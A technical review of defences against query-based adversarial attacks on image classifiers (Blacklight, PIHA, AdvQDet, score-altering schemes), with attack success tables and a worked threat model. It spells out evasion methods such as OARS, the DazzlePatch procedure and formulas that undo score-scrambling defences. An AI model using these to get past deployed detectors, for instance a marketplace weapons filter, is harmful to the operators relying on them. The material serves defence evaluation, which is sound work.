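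The strategy works because it needs little information. Finding one distance to within 1% of its possible range takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Blacklight's first salt has a separate number for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. If each number is one of 255 possibilities, the whole salt contains about 24,600 bits, and an OARS attacker can leave nearly all of them undiscovered. When a defence rejects queries instead of banning accounts, each query can also reveal up to one bit, twelve times the best rate for bans, and the attacker keeps the account.

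Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks. The table gives the results for 100 ImageNet photographs per attack, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The slope attack, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a chosen label, while any wrong label counted as success for the others. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Blacklight: success before → after | Queries with OARS | PIHA: success before → after | Queries with OARS |
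| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope attack (scores) | 0% → 100% | 10,551 | 14% → 92% | 8,578 |
| Square (scores) | 0% → 84% | 173 | 28% → 87% | 203 |
| HopSkipJump (label) | 0% → 50% | 27,620 | 0% → 91% | 29,998 |
| QEBA (label) | 0% → 50% | 37,924 | 0% → 96% | 22,947 |
| SurFree (label) | 0% → 93% | 1,006 | 0% → 100% | 1,892 |
| Boundary Attack (label) | 0% → 38% | 4,262 | 0% → 46% | 1,278 |

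On CIFAR-10, attack success against Blacklight rose from 0% to between 81% and 99%, with attacks averaging 145 to 3,302 queries. Repeating the test with 1,000 photographs gave similar rates.

The "before" figures count an attack as a failure at its first collision, which is stricter than Blacklight's actual rule of rejecting the query and letting the customer continue. When Feng and colleagues let SurFree replace rejected queries without adjusting the distance, it succeeded on 71% of ImageNet photographs against Blacklight and on all of them against PIHA. The slope attack, HopSkipJump and QEBA still failed every time against Blacklight, so they did need the adjustment.

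Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet, where an attacker who saw only the model's labels and needed it to output a specific one failed on half of the images. It gave less protection on a dataset of celebrity faces, where QEBA succeeded 93% of the time under the same conditions.

The defences also add little to the attacker's costs. On CIFAR-10, the slope attack needs about 900 queries with no defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase that Feng and colleagues report is about $18 per adversarial example, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

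### Stricter thresholds and combined detectors

An operator could respond by flagging pairs of images that are less alike. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by matching fingerprints that differed in up to 70% of their hashes, instead of 50%. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The rejections revealed the change, so the attacks spaced their queries further apart. Feng and colleagues also changed the window length or bin width while holding the false positive rate at 0.2%, but every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time, and the best one in each configuration reached at least 99%.

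Running Blacklight and PIHA together lowered attack success rates on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 67% for HopSkipJump and from 99% to 81% for the slope attack, but Square still succeeded 95% of the time. A combined detector also returns a single answer, "accepted" or "rejected", which the attacker can adjust to in the same way. When established image-matching methods replaced Blacklight's fingerprints, the slope attack succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

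The operator could instead hide rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues argue against this but did not test it. They expect an attacker to recognise random answers from their distribution. A random label may also be wrong, so sending the same unaltered photograph twice could produce a misclassification.

Hooda and colleagues' upper bound on detection rates is loose, but it helps explain why these repairs achieve so little. The bound would be the same whether an attacker knew all of the defence's secrets or none, which suggests that improving the feature extractor would help more than hiding it better.

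Other approaches look more promising. The defence from *Query Provenance Analysis* resisted OARS better in its designers' tests. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues found that attacks tailored to several stateful defences substantially reduced detection, but that randomly cropping and resizing each input lowered attack success by up to 26.5%.

### Randomised rounding and a test over time

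*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in June 2026 by De Zhang Lee, Han Fang and Ee-Chien Chang, describes a way to evade Blacklight with little probing. Moving roughly one pixel value per window by 50 levels, the width of a bin, changes most of the hashes, wherever the salt places the bin edges. The attacker needs to know the bin width and the window length, which they can estimate by trial and error, according to Lee and colleagues.

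Lee and colleagues combined these changes with the Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, with a random salt in use. Blacklight's designers had tried a similar disguise in 2022, but none of their attacks succeeded. Their disguise had to guarantee that no query matched an earlier one. The 2026 version is random and only makes a match unlikely, and this looser requirement may have made the queries more useful to the attack. Lee and colleagues show one adversarial example and give no success rate for this method, so its reliability is unclear.

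Their own defence has two phases. The first looks for similar queries, as Blacklight does, but it uses bins 80 levels wide and sometimes rounds a pixel value up at random. For CIFAR-10, a window of 20 values contains no randomly rounded value about 60% of the time. The defence makes new random choices for each query, so an attacker who learns an old choice can't use it to predict the next.

The second phase examines the classifier's scores, which the operator can see even if customers can't. It takes the class predicted for the first image in a group of similar queries and follows that class's score through the group. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the score should drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in frames from a fixed camera. They check with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation over time:

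Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1, …, h.

Here n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q means the scores are unlikely to be independent. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the defence raises an alarm if independent scores would produce a Q at least that large less than 2.5% of the time.

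Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 attack runs with 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over five attacks. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack queries detected | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attack queries detected | ImageNet: false positives |
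| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

(The paper summarises the false positive rate as at most 6%, but this is an average. With the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, it was 9%.)

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. In a second test, on 100 sequences of successive frames, Blacklight at its recommended settings flagged all 100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 96 for the ImageNet one, while the two-phase defence flagged none. This is good evidence that tracking scores over time can distinguish an attack from ordinary video. But scores from real cameras can drift too, for example when a car approaches or the light fades, and a few feeds can't cover every such case.

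The evidence that the defence resists adaptive attackers is much weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against the first phase, with 20 images from each collection and up to 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded, but on CIFAR-10 neither succeeded against ordinary Blacklight either, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% there. The 2026 versions of the attacks were evidently weaker or faced a stricter test, so their failure on CIFAR-10 is little evidence that the new defence works. The ImageNet comparison is more informative because the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images. Even so, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

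The test also doesn't show that the secret randomness helped. With ordinary rounding and the same wide bins, HopSkipJump settled on noise of up to 14.9 levels on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.5 against Blacklight. Adding the random rounding reduced the maximum from 14.9 to 13.7. Lee and colleagues say the randomness makes OARS choose too little noise. But both versions of the first phase stopped every attack, so the wider bins, which aren't secret, may have been enough.

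Nobody has yet tested an attacker who tries to defeat the check for drift over time. Such an attacker might be able to hide the drift by reordering queries, since the noisy copies used for one slope estimate don't depend on each other's answers. Lee and colleagues also didn't run their own evasion of Blacklight against their new defence. Short attacks may finish before the defence identifies them. On ImageNet, it identified an attack after 45 queries on average, while DPAttack's median is 39.

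### What a secret can still protect

A secret salt prevents some attacks, such as those that locate the edges of Blacklight's bins. The salt in the hashes also protects the stored history if somebody steals it, because a thief without the salt can't check whether the history includes a particular picture.

A customer can check whether someone else has submitted a picture, without knowing the salt, by sending it to the service and seeing whether it is rejected. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested this on Blacklight with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that other users had supposedly submitted and 1,000 that they had not. Blacklight rejected every image in the first group and none in the second. The attacker must already have the picture, or a close copy, and gets only one try with it before each reset, because the service stores the attacker's query too.

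Here, as with OARS, the service applies the secret on the attacker's behalf. Such a secret can stop attackers from computing collisions on their own computers, but they can still query the service. The secret's value therefore depends on how much each answer costs. In Feng and colleagues' tests against defences that reject queries, the extra answers cost at most about $18 per adversarial example.

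Bans make each answer harder to get, but perhaps not hard enough. Chen and colleagues' figure of thousands of accounts is for an attacker who wants to copy the encoder. Specifying a single distance takes only 6.6 bits. At 5.6 bits per account, an attacker would need two accounts in the ideal case, and seven if the operator closed accounts only at powers of two. Knowing the distance may not be enough to defeat this detector, though. Chen and colleagues gave it to the attacker in their hybrid surrogate attack, which still failed on most images.

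## How the assumptions change evaluation results

No standard attack succeeded against Blacklight in its designers' tests, but in Feng and colleagues' tests, adapted attacks beat it on up to 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The two results are compatible because the attackers were different. The table arranges tests of Blacklight by what the attacker had or did. Most rows use CIFAR-10, and the perturbation limit is 0.05 unless otherwise noted.

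| What the attacker has or does | Attacks tested | Outcome | Verdict on Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't know about the detector | Six standard attacks | 0% success | Stops everything |
| Rotates, shifts and zooms each query at random | The same six | 33% for Square, at most 1% for the others | Stops nearly everything |
| Knows everything except the salts, but ignores rejections | Three attacks, disguised to avoid any match | 0% | Stops everything |
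| Replaces each rejected query with another | The same six | 79% for SurFree, 7% for the Boundary Attack, 0% for the others | Depends on the attack |
| Uses rejections to space out the queries (OARS) | The same six | 81% to 99% | Fails |
| Does the same against a stricter threshold | The same six | Over 63%, with false positives up from 0.2% to 0.9% | Fails, and rejects more honest queries |
| Waits for the daily reset after each rejection | HopSkipJump | Takes about three years | Delays the attack |
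| May change pixels by 0.15 | HopSkipJump | Blacklight detects 55% of attacks | Misses almost half |
| Uses a short attack with added noise (ImageNet) | DPAttack, 100 queries | 43% success, no detections | Fails without noticing |

(In the first two rows, an attack counts as a failure as soon as Blacklight rejects one query.)

Ranking these attackers by knowledge alone would be misleading, since the one who knew everything except the salts did far worse than an OARS attacker, who doesn't need to know that a detector exists. Making an attack more elaborate can also weaken it. When Feng and colleagues added random rotations, shifts and zooms to the version of SurFree that replaces rejected queries, its success rate fell from 79% to 4%. A defence may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

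### What each measure leaves out

*Blacklight* defines the attack detection rate as the share of attacks that a defence detects at any point before they succeed. An attack flagged only once, at its 900th query, therefore counts the same as one flagged from the second query onwards. The difference may not matter if the operator closes the account, but if the operator only rejects the flagged query, the attacker carries on.

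The share of attack queries caught is more informative for a defence that rejects queries, but it doesn't show how useful the remaining queries were to the attacker. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Square attack against AdvQDet, a detector from 2024. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the queries, yet the attack succeeded on 14% of images. The paper also tested two attacks against the defence from *Query Provenance Analysis*. That defence caught 17% of the queries from one attack and under 3% from the other, but the first attack succeeded on more images (60%, compared with 35%).

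An attack's measured success rate depends on when the tester stops it. Feng and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per image, while some of the tests described below stopped at 1,000. For transfer attacks, papers usually compare methods after the same number of optimisation steps on the attacker's own model. Suya and colleagues argue that a real attacker cares about time rather than steps, and found that some attacks can run for more steps in the same time and succeed more often.

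A low attack success rate can also mean that researchers have neglected a setting. Suya and colleagues built the best attack then available for services that return scores for the top few classes, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so such a service can't be safer than one that returns labels alone, and the lower success rate is due to less developed attacks.

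Most papers average query counts over successful attacks only, which can make a good defence look like a gift to the attacker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that one form of Square needed 466 queries on average against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 21 against the defended one. But the success rate fell from 87.8% to 4.2%, so the 21 describes only the few easiest images. If failed attempts use the whole budget Q, the number of queries per adversarial example is

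q + Q · (1 − s) / s,

where q is the average over successes and s is the success rate. With Q = 1,000, this gives about 606 queries without the defence and 23,100 with it.

Counting the queries used in failed attacks also raises Feng and colleagues' cost estimates. HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on half of the ImageNet images against Blacklight, using 27,620 queries per success. If each failure used all 100,000 allowed queries, an adversarial example takes 127,620 queries on average, which costs $191 instead of $41 at $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

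The number of accounts an attack uses is meaningful only if the defence closes accounts. Blacklight doesn't, so an attack on it needs only one account, however difficult the attack is. Chen and colleagues' detector does, but the count is based on the assumption that the operator can't connect a new account with a closed one. A real operator might recognise a payment card or an internet address.

Researchers usually measure false positive rates on collections of unrelated photographs. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs, which look much more alike. It wrongly flagged 99.5% of pictures of one speed limit sign and 16% of stop signs. Requiring a closer match reduced these rates to 73% and 0.5%. Ali and colleagues counted only matches between different classes. Because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the picture it matched, every picture they counted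 would have received a wrong label. In their test on skin photographs, 97% of pictures of one type of cancer matched pictures labelled non-cancerous.

### Five tests for stateful defences

Ali and colleagues set out to check three defences whose designers had reported that OARS never succeeded against them. One was provenance analysis. AdvQDet compares images using a version of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures, with further training to recognise altered copies. GWAD, the detector from *Mind the Gap*, looks at how each query differs from the one before and learns which patterns of change are typical of attacks. Ali and colleagues propose that every stateful defence should go through five tests:

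1. Measure its false positive rate.
2. Attack it under an ℓ∞ limit as well as an ℓ2 one.
3. Restart the attack with new random choices after the history has expired.
4. Try several realistic perturbation limits.
5. Use an adaptive attack designed to get past the detector.

GWAD failed the ℓ∞ test against the ordinary Square attack. At ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on over 99% of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. At ε = 0.01, the attack still succeeded on 64% of images, and nearly all of the successful adversarial images also met the ℓ2 limit that GWAD's designers used.

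Provenance analysis also did worse under an ℓ∞ limit. The Square attack succeeded on 1% of ImageNet images with ℓ2 limits of 0.5 and 1.0, but on 32.5% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The comparison is probably unfair to the defence, because the ℓ∞ attacker could make much larger changes overall. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 change of 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4.

AdvQDet was harder to beat. OARS got only three of its 700 queries past the detector and used them up while trying to find a safe distance between queries. Ali and colleagues therefore designed a new attack, DazzlePatch:

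1. Cut out the centre of the target image, a square of 160 or 170 pixels a side.
2. For each query, paste it into a different photograph, so that about half of the picture is new every time.
3. Use Square to alter the centre until the classifier gives a wrong label, then keep going to make the classifier more confident in that label.
4. Put the original border back and submit the result.

The borrowed borders are allowed because only the final image has to stay within ε of the original. The extra confidence in step 3 makes the wrong label more likely to persist when the border changes. Without it, the success rate on a first run fell from 21% to 13.5%. The borders also have to be real photographs. When random noise replaced them, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of the queries and the attack succeeded on 5% of images.

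The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack on AdvQDet had succeeded after a number of runs. Each run had up to 700 queries and a fresh history. The last column gives the results with an added defence that randomly crops and resizes each input, which removes part of the borrowed border.

| Runs so far | Largest ε so far | Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against random cropping |
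| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

The 75.5% result comes from combining a new attack, 22 attempts and a higher perturbation limit. AdvQDet used a limit of 0.05, so its claim should be compared with the 39% result, which is still a serious failure. If the operator cleared the history daily, an attacker would need ten days and at most 7,000 queries per image.

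Random cropping reduced the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points. It prevented nearly half of the successes at ε = 0.05 and about a third when ε was higher. Ali and colleagues then adapted DazzlePatch to the cropping by using a smaller centre and 5,000 queries. Success on a first run rose from 11% to 17%. Cropping therefore makes the attack harder, but a patient attacker can regain some of the lost success. All these attackers could see scores, and Ali and colleagues leave a label-only version of DazzlePatch for future work.

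### Defences that alter the returned scores

Some defences mislead the attacker by changing the scores, without keeping a query history. They leave the top label unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. They assume that the attacker relies on the scores. They usually also assume a standard search, in which the attacker keeps a change to the input only if it reduces the margin L, the gap between the scores of the top two classes.

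Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, reverses the apparent direction of progress. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reports

2 · ⌊L/τ⌋ · τ + τ − L.

With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 1 appears as 5, so an attacker who tries to shrink the reported margin increases the true one. The obvious response is to search in the opposite direction. To counter this, AAA has another version based on a sine wave, which misleads the attacker in some places and not in others.

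Two groups bypassed the second version in much the same way. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) let the attacker switch direction after 23 changes in a row without progress. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) report that their attack, Pendulum, raised success rates by more than 35%.

Fu and colleagues' own defence mixes two lines. Within an interval that starts at zero, it reports one of

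- upper line: hτ + (1 − h) · L
- lower line: hτ − h · L

and alternates between them in narrow strips. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 3 appears as 3.9 or 0.9, depending on the strip. Suppose the attacker sees 0.9 and then finds a better image with a true margin of 2. The service reports 3.2 or 1.2, both of which look worse, so the attacker rejects the improvement.

The defence was tested against the Square attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attack. The table shows the share of images that one network, WideResNet-50, still labelled correctly. Simulated annealing accepts some changes that look worse, with a probability that falls over time.

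| How the attacker searches | No defence | AAA, simple version | AAA, sine version | Dashed Line Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts only apparent progress | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of the changes that look worse | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

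The worst case for Fu and colleagues' defence is probably much lower than the 60.9% accuracy they give. That figure comes from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left 58.1% of images correctly labelled even with no defence.

Dashed Line Defense has no effect on label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The label-only attack DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images against ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries at the same limit, and adding the defence to that network would not change the figure.

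An attacker who knows τ and h can also undo the defence. In the example, the upper line never goes below 1.8 and the lower line never goes above it, so the reported margin shows which line produced it. A reported margin of 0.9 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.9) / 0.3 = 3. A reported margin of 3.9 must come from the upper line, so the true margin is again (3.9 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the reported margin as the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. An operator could keep τ and h secret and replace them easily, but someone would have to check whether queries can reveal them.

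Their theoretical guarantee covers only a version that chooses between the lines at random. They advise against using that version because an attacker can send the same image repeatedly until both answers appear.

Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the classifier's raw scores by one random number per query. This too leaves the labels alone, so it does nothing against label-only attacks. An attacker who sees precise probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the top three classes could cancel the multiplier by computing

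log(p₁/p₂) / log(p₁/p₃),

which doesn't depend on the random number and reaches zero where the top two classes tie.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a defence that uses the network's own gradients to choose false scores for each query, so that their slope points away from the true one. When the attacker was limited to 1,000 queries, the defence reduced the success rate of the Square attack under an ℓ∞ limit from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network. Prediction takes about 15% longer with the defence.

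The evidence on adaptive attackers is thin. The paper reports two adaptive attacks, both on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers to remove randomness, but gradient confusion always gives the same answer to the same image, so averaging uses more queries without helping the attacker. The other is Pendulum, an attack designed to beat the AAA defence. The paper gives the higher of the two success rates, 30.1%, as the worst case, although the ordinary Square attack reached 33.8%.

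The budget of 1,000 queries is also small for testing a defence that works by slowing the attacker down. In ten ImageNet examples, the false slope was roughly 25 to 84 degrees away from the true one. A small step in any direction less than 90 degrees off still reduces the true margin, so an attacker with more queries might succeed. The tests counted any wrong label as a success and did not include label-only attacks, which the defence can't affect.

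Honest customers also receive the altered scores. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 per image on average, about twice as much as with AAA. A customer who acts only on predictions above 90% confidence might notice the difference.

### Compression, automatic checks and human viewers

Laboratory tests usually count an attack as successful once the classifier gives the wrong label. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, asked whether the image would still work in practice, where it might have to survive JPEG compression, get past an automatic check for altered images and look normal to people. They made 150 attempts with each of four attacks, at ε = 0.1, to get a classifier that returned scores to label cats as dogs.

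Square found an adversarial example in 137 of the 150 attempts, but 85% of its images lost at least 0.05 of their confidence score after compression. For SimBA, which changes one pixel value at a time, 98% of images lost that much. A detector trained on frequency patterns could also easily recognise Square's images. SimBA's images were harder to detect, but they did poorly in a survey that asked 127 people how altered the pictures looked.

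Panebianco and colleagues' own attack, ECLIPSE, smooths its changes with a blur. Their detector did no better than chance on ECLIPSE's images. After compression, 89% of the images lost less than 0.3 in confidence, but only 19% lost less than 0.05. Some of the 89% may no longer have worked, because ECLIPSE stops once the score for "dog" passes 0.5. An image with the median loss of 0.15 may end up near 0.35, and "dog" may no longer be its top label.

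Compression hinders an attacker most when it happens after the search, for example when they test images on one service and post them on another. If the service compresses every query before classifying it, the results already reflect the compression and the attack can adjust to it. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker's test queries go through the same processing as the final image.

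### A worked threat model

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can send queries before the final attempt, what the service returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. A threat model for a stateful defence must also include assumptions about accounts, time and secrets.

A hypothetical marketplace checks sellers' photographs and refuses pictures of weapons. It returns "accepted" or "refused", without scores. A detector like Blacklight compares each upload with earlier ones from all accounts and returns an error if it finds a match. The figures below are for one attacker who wants one particular photograph accepted.

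| Part | Assumption | Test it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of photographs | Attack 1,000 photographs that the classifier correctly refuses. At most 38 successes support the claim with 95% confidence |
| Perturbation limit | ℓ∞ distance of at most 0.05 before the site's JPEG compression | Compress every query and final image as the site does. Repeat at 0.10 and with an ℓ2 limit |
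| Output | One of three answers: accepted, refused or error | Run at least four label-only attacks, including a short one and one that avoids refusals |
| Queries | 5,000 per photograph across all accounts | Report success after 20, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and include failures in the average cost |
| Accounts | 100 accounts at $5 each. The site closes each one at its seventh refusal | Stop each attack at 700 refusals. Check the price of accounts twice a year |
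| Time | 30 days, with the history cleared every 24 hours | Restart each attack 30 times with an empty history. Also test an attacker who pauses after every error |
| Knowledge | The full design, but not the weights or the two 128-bit salts | Run OARS, then give an outside team three months to design a new attack |
| Secrets | The site replaces both salts every 24 hours | Try to extract them through queries. Repeat the attacks with one day's salts leaked |
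| Attacker's own data | 50,000 similar photographs and one surrogate model | Submit up to ten transfer attacks per photograph |
| Honest traffic | One million uploads a day, 20% of them near-duplicates, with at most 0.1% wrongly rejected | Replay a full day of real uploads, duplicates included. At most 1,000 wrong rejections |

The operator should also compare the number of refusals an attacker can incur with the number an attack needs. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test on a commercial filter, the stealthy version of RayS needed a median of 79 refusals per image, though with a looser perturbation limit of about 0.125. An attacker who can incur 700 refusals has almost nine times that many, so closing accounts alone is unlikely to stop the attack, and the marketplace depends on its detector.

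The price of accounts can change even if the operator does nothing. At $0.26, the average price of an American phone verification in 2025, the attacker's $500 would buy about 1,900 accounts instead of 100. That would allow over 13,000 refusals, and the tests that stopped at 700 refusals would no longer support the claim.
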